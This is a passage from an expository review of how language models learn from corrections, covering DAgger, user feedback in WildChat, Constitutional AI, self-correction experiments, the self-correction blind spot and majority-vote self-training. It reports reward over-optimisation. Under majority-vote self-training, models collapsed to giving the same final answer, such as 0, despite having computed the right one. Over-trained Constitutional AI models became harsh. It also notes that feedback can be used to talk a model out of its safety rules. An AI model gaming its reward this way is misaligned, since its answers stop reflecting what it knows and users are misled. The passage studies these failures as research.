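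Σ [ 1 − (1 − ε)^t ].

With T = 100 and ε = 1%, this comes to about 37 wrong steps. With T = 200 it is about 114, so doubling the length of the task roughly triples the errors. When εT is small, the sum is close to εT²/2, so it grows with the square of T. The general worst-case bound for imitation is T²ε, which for T = 100 is 100 errors, the same as getting every step wrong.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner first trains on demonstrations. Then it acts, and the expert records what she would have done in each situation it reaches, including the bad ones. The learner trains again on these labels and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. The expert can share control in the early rounds. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes the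 acting policy as a mixture of expert and learner whose weights change from round to round.

If the learner now errs in 1% of the situations it reaches itself, and can recover at once, a 100-step task has about one wrong step instead of 37. If recovery takes up to u steps, the number of wrong steps is about u × ε × T, which is five when u = 5. If one mistake ruins the whole task, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. Reaching the same 1% may also take more labels, because the learner has to handle a wider range of situations. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The benefit therefore comes from correcting the situations the learner reaches, and the corrector doesn't have to be human.

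Language models face the same problem because each token depends on the ones before it. A model trained only on flawless solutions has had no training in continuing from its own mistakes. The mathematics worker who replaced a wrong step and let the model continue supplied that training.

In robotics, a common variant lets the person decide when to step in. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses this variant to train a model that turns camera images and a written command into movements. The robot attempts a task, and a person labels the outcome. If the robot is making a mistake, an expert may take control remotely to correct it. A second network learns from all these attempts to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished. If it predicts 100 steps and, ten steps later, predicts 80, the robot has progressed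 ten steps more than expected, so those ten steps count as good. The robot's model then trains on every action, each labeled good or bad, and is given the "good" label when in use.

On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of jobs the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures. It made espresso for 13 hours without a break and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. Interventions explain only part of the improvement, since the robot also learned from unaided attempts. A robot that imitates an operator can at best match the operator, so Amin and colleagues rely on practice to go beyond human speed. People still have to spend time labeling outcomes, stepping in and resetting the scene.

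### Corrections in ordinary conversation

Users often correct chat assistants unprompted, and unlike contractors, they know their own circumstances. Their corrections come closer than any other kind to being both context-dependent and available at scale.

Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. It classed 26.5% as another attempt at an earlier request with feedback included, and only 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn, feedback made up 83% of user messages. These messages averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests.

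The count depends on how well a model can recognise a correction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand, and they too found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. GPT-4o-mini caught only 36% of these cases, even with an improved prompt. An automatic count is therefore rough, though GPT-4o may do better.

Liu and colleagues sort complaints into four kinds. The receptionist might rephrase her request, say only that the program is wrong, say that the day should come first, or ask for something that was missing. Only some of these messages contain the information needed to fix the error. Training on praise could reward the wrong behaviour, because users in a sample of conversations tended to praise a model for answering improper requests that it should have refused.

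### Turning a reply into an update

A user's reply is neither a score nor a better answer, so training needs a way to convert it. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the model's own ability to understand the reply. In their example of the question whether water is wet, the model answered "YES, water is wet." and the user replied "I said YES or NO only." The method shows the model the original request again, this time together with the reply, and asks how probable each token of the old answer is now. For the token in position i, the signal is

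A_i = log P(token i | request, reply, earlier tokens) − log P(token i | request, earlier tokens).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gave "YES" a probability of 0.70 before and gives it 0.77 with the user's reply in its context. The signal is ln(0.77/0.70) = +0.10, so training makes "YES" slightly more likely. The probability of the comma after it falls from 0.60 to 0.03, so its signal is ln(0.03/0.60) = −3.0, and training makes it much less likely. The user never mentioned the comma, but that is where the one-word answer became a sentence. One reply therefore gives a separate correction for every token, whereas a thumbs-down would have marked the whole answer as bad, including the correct "YES".

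The wording of the second prompt matters because a complaint about a full sentence suggests that the model wrote one, which would make the comma more probable. To prevent this, the prompt presents the reply as a future message, with an instruction to use it as guidance. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, the signals for a whole answer add up to the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. A reply on a new subject, such as "What is 27 × 4?", hardly changes the probabilities and so produces almost no update.

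They trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected because it contains feedback. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test, and by smaller or similar amounts on creative writing, difficult requests and general knowledge. Training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations still raised the AlpacaEval score to 50.7%, but slightly lowered the score on difficult requests. The 4-billion-parameter version gained 8 points on AlpacaEval and lost about 1 on difficult requests.

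These gains are modest, but they come from data that companies already have. The test was also hard in DAgger's terms, because the users were correcting old ChatGPT models, and the models in training had to learn from those models' mistakes rather than their own. But Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules.

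The one-word answer suits a general update because the request contains the instruction. The receptionist's reply, "we write the day first", would produce an equally clear signal on the date-handling tokens, but that signal would be safe to apply to other users only if her request mentions Leeds.

### What the user's words add

Users who complain about an answer mark it as bad and usually say something about why. Several studies separate these two kinds of information by comparing training that uses the user's words with training that doesn't.

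Jin and colleagues had the Llama model rewrite unsatisfactory answers using the user's follow-up, then applied DPO with the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. In a control, the model wrote the new answer from scratch without seeing the follow-up. OpenAI's o3 compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's originals on conversations from 100 WildChat users. The untrained model won 32.5% of the time, the control 46.3%, and the model trained with the follow-ups 52.0%. The follow-ups therefore account for 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain, and the rest came from training on fresh answers.

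Filtering mattered more than the follow-ups did. Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard poor examples, including rewrites that scored below the original answer. In their ablation test, the gain was 23.4 points with this filter and 2.5 without it, because the unfiltered user corrections were too noisy to help much. In a small study, ten participants preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time.

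To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama write the assistant's side of the conversations. The users were therefore complaining about answers that are no longer in the data, which may have made their feedback look less useful than it was.

The *DRIFT* method trains models using users' dissatisfaction. GPT-4 labeled users as dissatisfied in about 12% of WildFeedback conversations and satisfied in 5%. *DRIFT* treats each answer that disappointed a user as the rejected one and a new answer from the model in training as the preferred one, without checking that the new one is better. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a benchmark of real and often complex requests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after correcting for length, so a good part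 of the gain came from longer answers.

The model was normally given the complaint when it wrote the new answer, but hiding the complaint made little difference. This suggests that the benefit came from having a bad answer to move away from. Rejected answers scored by GPT-4 also worked in place of those from dissatisfied users. With them, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.3 points on WildBench and the 14-billion-parameter model gained 4.2, compared with best gains of 3.0 and 3.3, respectively, from real complaints.

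User satisfaction was a worse training signal. A rival method that treated the answers users liked as the preferred ones lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score to 37.9 after two rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on all the logged answers, and its AlpacaEval score halved. The answers came from ChatGPT models of 2023 and 2024, and an answer that pleased a user then can be worse than what a newer model writes on its own.

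Liu and colleagues put the value of the words to the most direct test. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer, either from the request alone or with the old answer and the complaint in view. Then they fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the new answers. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions that people wrote for the purpose, and WildBench has longer, more complex ones. The scores without and with the complaint were:

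| Conversations from | Model | MT-Bench, without → with | WildBench, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

The complaints helped on the short questions in three of four cases and hurt on the complex ones in every case. Vicuna even fell below its starting score of 26.0 on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely.

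Their other experiment supports this. A reward model compared the two kinds of new answer on the LMSYS conversations. It rated the answer written with the complaint higher 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint. The answers were the same in both tests, so many of the changes were right for that user but wrong, or at least unnecessary, for anyone else who sent the same request. Fine-tuning then taught the models to make such changes for everybody. For example, if one user complains that a chart has no y-axis label, the model learns to add things that the next user didn't ask for.

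This only appears to conflict with NVIDIA's finding that critiques helped on hard requests and not on easy ones, because NVIDIA's editor receives a critique of the particular answer it is changing. Liu and colleagues' models had to learn from thousands of complaints and then answer without any. Benchmarks add to the problem because a judge that sees only the request can't credit a correction that depends on the user.

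The part of premise 2 about users expressing corrections holds up well. Users state what is wrong in a sentence or two, and models can often act on it while it is still in their context. The evidence that training can use what they say is weaker. Jin and colleagues try to keep the user's circumstances attached to the correction by adding a summary of each user's history to the training prompt. When their model was given such summaries in use as well as in training, its win rate on personalisation rose from 54.6% to 62.5%. But such a summary records that a user likes expert detail or a formal tone, and would probably have left out a brother's divorce.

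## What counts as self-generated correction

Premise 3 is that a model cannot produce an equivalent signal from its own outputs. Whether that is true depends a lot on what counts as the model's own, which researchers define differently. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the narrowest definition in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They call self-correction "intrinsic" when a model tries to fix its answer without feedback from people, other models or tools. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, also include corrections that use a search engine or a code interpreter, as long as a language model does the rewriting. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, also allow teacher models and automatic verifiers, and use "self" to mean only that people don't have to label or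 correct anything once the self-improvement loop is running.

On the broadest definition, an assistant that trains against a unit test expecting 3 April is improving itself. This definition is sensible for discussing automation, but it would make premise 3 false by definition, because the test contains the same fact the receptionist knew. Premise 3 is about where information comes from, so the narrow definition suits it better. On that definition, a self-generated correction brings in no new outside information about the case.

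### Four kinds, and what each takes from outside

The simplest kind of self-generated correction is to ask a model to check its answer and write it again. If the request follows only wrong answers, the model can infer that it made a mistake, which can help a lot, whereas a request that follows every answer carries no information about any of them. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions on common sense and stopped the review as soon as the answer was right. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% in at most two rounds. But each question has five options, so random guessing among the untried ones would have fixed half the wrong answers in two rounds and reached about 88%.

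A model can also criticise its own answer using written principles and then revise it. People usually write the principles to describe the quality they want, but the model has to judge whether a particular answer has it. Fine-tuning on the revised answers turns the model's corrections into a training signal.

A model can also score its own outputs, for example by choosing the better of two, and these scores then replace human comparisons in training. The prompt that asks for the judgment still comes from outside the model, and so does much of the model's idea of a good answer if it has already been trained on human preferences.

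The last kind needs no explicit judgement. A majority-vote reward favours the answer the model gives most often, and a confidence reward favours answers the model was sure of. Only the questions and a rule for when two answers match come from outside the model. With the assistant's ten date programs, a majority-vote reward would favour the month-first majority.

All four rely on knowledge that the model got from text written by people, so "self-generated" can't mean free of human influence.

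### Hard cases

A second copy of the same model counts as "self" if it sees only what the first copy saw, because its verdict is then another sample from the same source. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems. The copies got 83.2% right after one round of debate, which used six responses, and 83.0% after a second round, which brought the total to nine. Taking the majority answer among the same number of independent responses was more accurate, at 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. A copy that can search the clinic's records does not count as "self", because the records are new information.

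A stronger model acting as judge is an outside source, since it may have information that the first model lacks, but how much it adds varies. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, tested Mistral-7B on questions that invite a stereotyped answer when the correct one is that the text doesn't give enough information. On questions about age, Mistral gave the unbiased answer 58.6% of the time, and 87.0% with an instruction to avoid bias. Feedback from DeepSeek's much larger chat model raised this to 98.8%. But Mistral reached 99.3% with no outside feedback when it reasoned step by step under the instruction, so the larger model apparently added little that Mistral couldn't produce on its own.

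Whether correction under a human-written rubric counts as self-generated depends on what the rubric contains. "Dates should follow local custom" specifies what to check, but the judge still has to know the custom. "All our clinics put the day first" includes that fact, so a person has made the correction in advance and the model only applies it. In both cases a person wrote the criterion, and the judgement on each answer is self-generated if the model that wrote the answer also judges it.

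Reward from unit tests is an external check. If the model writes the tests itself, the signal is partly external and partly self-generated. Running the program shows what it does, so even a test written by the model would reveal the crash on empty cells. But the expected date in the test would still be the model's guess, so the test would accept 4 March even if that guess were wrong.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

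*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known system that combines self-critique with scoring against written principles. Anthropic built it to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without having people label which answers were harmful.

The researchers started with an assistant they had trained by RLHF only to be helpful. In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant names an app for it. The researchers then tell it to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. The assistant revised each answer four times, each time under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. It sometimes wrote a revision when it should have written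 a critique, so the researchers added worked examples of both to its prompt.

Next, they fine-tuned a pre-trained model to give the revised answers straight away, leaving the critiques out of the training pairs. To preserve helpfulness, they also included the original assistant's answers to ordinary requests.

The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually one that had only been pre-trained, received them as options A and B, along with a principle from a second list of 16. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model's probabilities for the letters A and B became the label. If it gave A 0.3 and B 0.1, the label would be 75% for A. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones, probably because the probabilities roughly matched how often the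 model was right. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities came so close to 0% or 100% that the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%.

Finally, they trained a reward model on these labels together with human comparisons for helpfulness, and ran reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF. People and models contributed the following:

| Ingredient | From people | From models |
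|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for revising, 16 for comparing | none |
| Prompts designed to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | none |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | none | 182,831 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | none | 965,442 |
| Comparisons to test the finished models | 18,409 | none |

The harmlessness labels count as self-generated if the criterion is whether humans supplied them. The feedback model was usually a different model from the assistant, but it came from Anthropic's pre-trained series and had no information about the case that the assistant lacked. Humans supplied all the helpfulness labels.

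Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison was biased towards the new method, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question. The older human labels came from workers who had no such instruction and tended to reward dodging. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a written principle can be changed quickly than that a model judges harm better than people do.

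The self-critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the first answers. For the largest models, skipping the critique made little difference. The improvement seems to have come mostly from the instruction to remove harm, and little from finding the exact fault. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that Mistral succeeded in making its own text less toxic more often than it correctly chose the less toxic of two versions. A model can therefore improve an answer in a way that people have specified without being a good judge of the result.

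Too much reinforcement learning also made models harsh, or led them to add stock reassurances to most of their replies to provocative prompts. These models had over-optimised a score that came partly from a model.

Harmlessness suits this approach because Anthropic wanted much the same answer for everybody who asks about a neighbour's wifi.

### The dispute over unaided review

Naming a direction such as "less harmful" doesn't help a model find out whether its answer to a mathematics problem is wrong. By 2023, several papers had reported that models could find their own errors and improve their reasoning by reviewing it. Huang and colleagues repeated some of these experiments without telling the model when it was right. They asked the model for an answer, a review of that answer, and then a new answer based on the review. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after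 one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" concluded that the models couldn't tell whether their reasoning was correct. The wrong options in its common-sense test often look relevant, so asking a model to look again could move it from the right answer to a wrong one.

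The size of the drop depended on the prompt's wording. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% when the prompt asked it to report serious problems, but only to 91.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. The test used 200 questions, so half a percentage point is one question, and the declines for the stronger models are weak evidence. The finding that none of the prompts produced an improvement is more reliable.

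Some of the earlier gains came from a poor first prompt. In one writing task, where the text had to include a given set of concepts, review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. But the review prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller explanation into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any review, and review lowered the score to 75.1.

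Kamoi and colleagues found both problems across the wider literature up to May 2024. They argue that a fair test must start from the best answer the model could have given with the information available to the reviewer. A study that allows web search only during the review is unfair by this standard, since the model could have searched before answering. A study that uses the known answer to guide the review is unrealistic, because anyone who has the answer doesn't need the model. After setting such studies aside, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check separately, such as a list of Yorkshire towns.

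The survey found that correction did work when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the output of a code interpreter, or when it had been through large-scale fine-tuning for correction.

### Training a model to revise

The obvious way to train a model to correct itself is to fine-tune it on cases where it fixed its own mistakes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. Before any training, asking for a second attempt lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After fine-tuning on successful fixes, a second attempt still lowered accuracy, from 55.4% to 41.2%. After fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones, a second attempt raised it slightly, from 52.4% to 54.2%.

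Part of the trouble was distribution shift, the problem DAgger addresses. The model got better at correcting the mistakes it had trained on but worse at correcting its own new ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes this by training the model on its current mistakes, but it led to another failure. A model can earn full reward by getting the first answer right and leaving it unchanged, which is easier to learn than correcting a wrong one.

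Their method, SCoRe, has two stages to prevent this. The first trains only the second answer and uses a KL penalty to hold the first answers close to those of the original model, so there are still mistakes to repair. The second trains both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 3, keeping a right answer earns 1, leaving a wrong one earns nothing and spoiling a right one costs 2.

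After this training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The gain was 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 points without the bonus. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained the same way improved from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts.

Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on mathematics, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Nearly all of it came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where it did this fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, which accounts for 14.4 points. The share it changed from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

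The model wrote every answer in its training data, which the paper calls entirely self-generated, but an answer checker or a set of unit tests provided the reward, so the corrective signal was external. In use, the trained model keeps or revises its answers without such a check. Training with an external check can therefore produce self-correction that later works without one, on problems whose answers nobody has supplied.

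Reasoning models have made self-checking common, since they write out long chains of working and often go back over them before answering. Huang and colleagues' finding is about the chat models of 2023.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model that fails to fix an error may not know any better, or it may know and not use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the false statement that 1 + 1 is 3 appears in the user's message. In the other, it appears as the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The question and the error are identical, and only the markers that show who is speaking differ. The blind spot is

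1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors when they are attributed to the user but 28% when they are its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates.

The benchmark has 286 trivial tasks, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors, and 448 problems with errors that a language model actually made. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some recovered slightly more often from their own errors than from the user's.

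Tsui traces the difference to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the typical example contains no word that signals a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. People who write demonstrations submit only the finished answer, and people who compare answers prefer one without false starts, so human feedback may have trained models not to correct themselves visibly.

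Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on its own errors rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, about the same as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have had what they needed to correct the error. But every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" might lead a model to abandon a right answer, which is how GPT-3.5 lost so much accuracy in 2023.

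Training had a similar effect. Tsui fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Less than 2% of the examples were about mathematics, though most of the benchmark is. The examples came from reasoning models, so the training data wasn't self-generated, but it taught the model a habit of correcting errors rather than the answers.

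He also examined the internal activity of two small models. He averaged the difference in activity between the two versions of each problem, then subtracted that average from the model's activity while it was processing its own error. The models then corrected themselves more often, whereas subtracting a random pattern of the same size generally had little effect. The word "Wait" hardly changed activity along the direction of the average difference, so there seem to be at least two separate ways to trigger a correction.

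*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) later offered a more ambitious explanation. It treats an error as a small disturbance that each step of generation either enlarges or shrinks. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a blind spot occurs exactly when the overall growth factor, ρ, is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction when its effect exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

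There are good reasons to doubt this theory. It predicts a blind spot only when ρ is 1 or more, but the threshold is then zero or negative, so any word should work. It also assumes that a user's error enters the model as text while the model's own error spreads through its internal states. In a language model, both are text that later steps take as input, and Tsui's design makes them identical except for the speaker. Petrova and Vejsiu also report a starting blind spot of 64.5% across four models, but their own measurements for those models average about 36%. The training-data account is much better supported, because changing the data changed the behaviour.

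### Failures of use and failures of knowledge

The size of the blind spot is weak evidence of how often models miss errors they could have fixed. Most of the errors in the benchmark were planted, and a model may easily reject a mistake it would never have made. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. He treats this as a lower bound on the share they could have fixed, because a model may know enough to fix an error and still miss it in a user's message. Most natural errors could still reflect a lack of knowledge or ability.

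Premise 3 looks wrong for errors that models have the knowledge to fix. One uninformative word, or a few thousand examples on other subjects, can get a model to correct such an error without anyone supplying a fact about the case.

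## When a model can learn from its own judgement

A model that corrects a mistake after reading the word "Wait" already had the information it needed to avoid it. It will still make the mistake for the next user unless training changes its parameters. Training can fix such mistakes without new information when the model judges answers better than it writes them. The model writes several answers and judges which are better, and training makes those more likely.

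### The generation-verification gap

Someone who has failed for an hour to finish a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. Language models often have a similar advantage, and Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define a measure of what a model can gain from it. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let w(x, y) be a weight that comes from the model's own judgement of that answer. Reweighting the answers gives a new distribution,

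P_w(y | x) = P(y | x) × w(x, y) / Σ P(y′ | x) × w(x, y′),

where the sum runs over all answers y′. The generation-verification gap is the difference in average quality:

gap = (average score of answers drawn from P_w) − (average score of answers drawn from P).

Suppose a model gets half its sums right, then checks them, accepting 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 sums it keeps 40 right and 20 wrong, so 67% of those it keeps are right, up from 50%, a gap of 17 points. If it also accepted 80% of the wrong sums, the gap would be zero, even though it would still recognise most of the right ones. Researchers need the true answers to calculate the gap, so they can measure it only on questions that somebody has already answered.

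The receptionist's assistant has no gap to use when her request doesn't mention Leeds, because it can't learn where the clinic is by judging its own drafts.

### Sharpening

If the model's judgement is simply a preference for answers it already finds likely, the effect of training is to make likely answers likelier still. *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, the 2024 paper that attributed such gains to "hidden knowledge", calls this sharpening. RLHF aims for probabilities proportional to P_start × e^(r/β). If the reward r is the logarithm of the answer's own starting probability, this becomes

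P_start^(1 + 1/β).

If one answer starts at 60% and the only other answer starts at 40%, the first rises to 69% with β = 1, 77% with β = 0.5 and 99% with β = 0.1. The formula does not depend on which answer is right, so if the right answer starts at 40%, it falls to 31%, 23% and 1% respectively.

Sharpening therefore never changes which answer the model gives most often. It lets a user get that answer by asking once, instead of asking a hundred times and counting which answer is most common.

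### Majority vote as a reward

The most widely studied way to do this uses a majority-vote reward. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, set it out as a loop:

1. Take a batch of questions without their answers.
2. Have the current model write n solutions to each question.
3. Find the most common final answer to each question.
4. Give each solution y the reward r(y) = 1 if its final answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
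5. Make one reinforcement-learning update with these rewards, and start again with the updated model.

Suppose five solutions to one question end in 7, 7, 9, 7 and 9. The majority answer is 7, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.6. Training subtracts that average from each reward. The difference is 0.4 for solutions ending in 7, which become more likely, and -0.6 for those ending in 9, which become less likely. The update is the same whether the true answer is 7 or 9. If all five solutions agree, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

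Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. The model is right 60% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30, so its accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. A majority of five votes is right 68% of the time on the 70 questions and 32% of the time on the 30, which makes 57% of the labels correct. The gap between the labels' accuracy and the model's is only about 3 points, but the loop repeats, and each update makes the next vote more lopsided. A model trained to the limit on its own most common answers gets all 70 right and all 30 wrong. Its accuracy is then 70%, and the gap is zero because its votes are unanimous.

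The model gained 28 points on the questions it usually answered correctly and lost 12 on the other 30 questions, for a net gain of 16. Before training, someone who asked one of those 30 questions several times would have seen the right answer occasionally. After training, the model never gives the right answer to them, and it answers them as consistently as it answers the others.

The 70% limit assumes that what the model learns from one question has no effect on the others. Real models share parameters across questions, which can make the result much worse or somewhat better.

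### Gains followed by collapse

Shafayat and colleagues ran the loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical pre-training, using 16 problems per update and 32 solutions per problem. They tested it on competition problems outside the training sets. The model's peak accuracy was about double its accuracy before training. With two of the three training sets, it roughly matched the peak of a model trained on the true answers.

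The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,400 harder problems. The self-trained model's accuracy at first rose as fast as that of the model trained on true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the other model's final performance, and then fell steeply while the other model kept improving slowly. The fall coincided with a sudden jump in the majority-vote reward and in the KL divergence from the original model. By then the self-trained model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

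A model that gives the same final answer in every solution to every problem earns the maximum reward, because every vote is unanimous and every solution earns 1. In the example of the 100 questions, always choosing the same option would earn full reward. If the true answers split evenly, the model would get 50% of them right, which is below where it started. Over-optimisation also affects reward models fitted to human judgements, but here the reward can reach its maximum without any of the quality it was meant to measure.

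Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found the same failure in science. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 problems with a majority-vote reward. Its accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates because the model had converged on answering 0 to every problem. They print two of its solutions. In one, the model correctly calculated how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. The other solution also contains the right result and ends in 0. In these cases, at least, the model could still solve the problem, but training had taught it to answer 0 instead.

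Of the models Rahman and colleagues tried, only those with extra mathematical pre-training improved under majority vote, in mathematics and in science. Rewarding a model for its confidence led to collapse in every setting. Even these tests relied on some outside help, because the researchers had used the true answers beforehand to remove problems that a model always or never solved.

### Ways to delay the collapse

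Stopping training early avoids most of the damage. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems, and used the true answers to find when accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was close to its best at the same point. This method needs very few true answers, but it can't work without them, because the majority-vote reward keeps rising as accuracy falls.

Two other remedies used no true answers during training. In one, the original model voted on every problem before training, and those votes served as fixed labels. The model could no longer raise its reward by changing what it agreed on, and training was stable, with about the same accuracy as before. In the other, Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of DAPO where the original votes were most lopsided. The model kept improving over three passes and roughly matched training with true answers on the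 whole set. Lopsided votes are more often right, and a model that can already solve most of its problems has less to gain from a shortcut.

Rahman and colleagues instead trained the model on many problems with correct answers before the loop began, which let later training work without answers. The standard instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B gained nothing from majority vote. The base version did gain after fine-tuning on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning and correct final answers, and it gained more if it had first been trained on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning didn't work, probably because this Llama model often reached right answers through reasoning that didn't support them, so rewarding the answer reinforced little that would help with a new problem.

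### The distance from true answers

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* used votes, but a model can also judge its solutions one at a time. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested this on puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver has to work out which from their statements. Each puzzle has one solution, which a program can check, and adding people makes the puzzle harder.

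A single model wrote solutions and then judged each one several times. If the share of "correct" verdicts passed a threshold, such as 60%, the solution counted as good, and if the share of "incorrect" verdicts passed it, the solution counted as bad. Qi and colleagues discarded the rest and applied DPO to pairs of good and bad solutions. In a variant with revision, the model rewrote a solution it had judged wrong, and the pair consisted of the old version and a new one it judged right. For comparison, they also trained models on pairs labelled with the true solutions. All the models trained on puzzles with two to five people at most and took tests with two to eight. The figures below are the percentage of test puzzles solved:

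| Model and training | Before | Own judgement | True solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, one round | 7.8 | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, one round | 31.0 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, easy puzzles, then harder ones | 31.0 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, one round, with revision for own judgement | 47.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

Qi and colleagues describe a persistent gap of 8 to 13 points for the 4B model between learning from its own judgement and learning from true solutions, but the 13-point figure compares one round of self-judgement with two rounds of true solutions. With equal numbers of rounds, the gap was about 6 points after one round and 8 after two, and self-judgement achieved 62% of the possible gain in both cases. The 12B model achieved 87% of the possible gain, but true solutions also helped it less, adding 6 points compared with 16 for the 4B model. The smallest model was probably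 too poor a judge to gain much.

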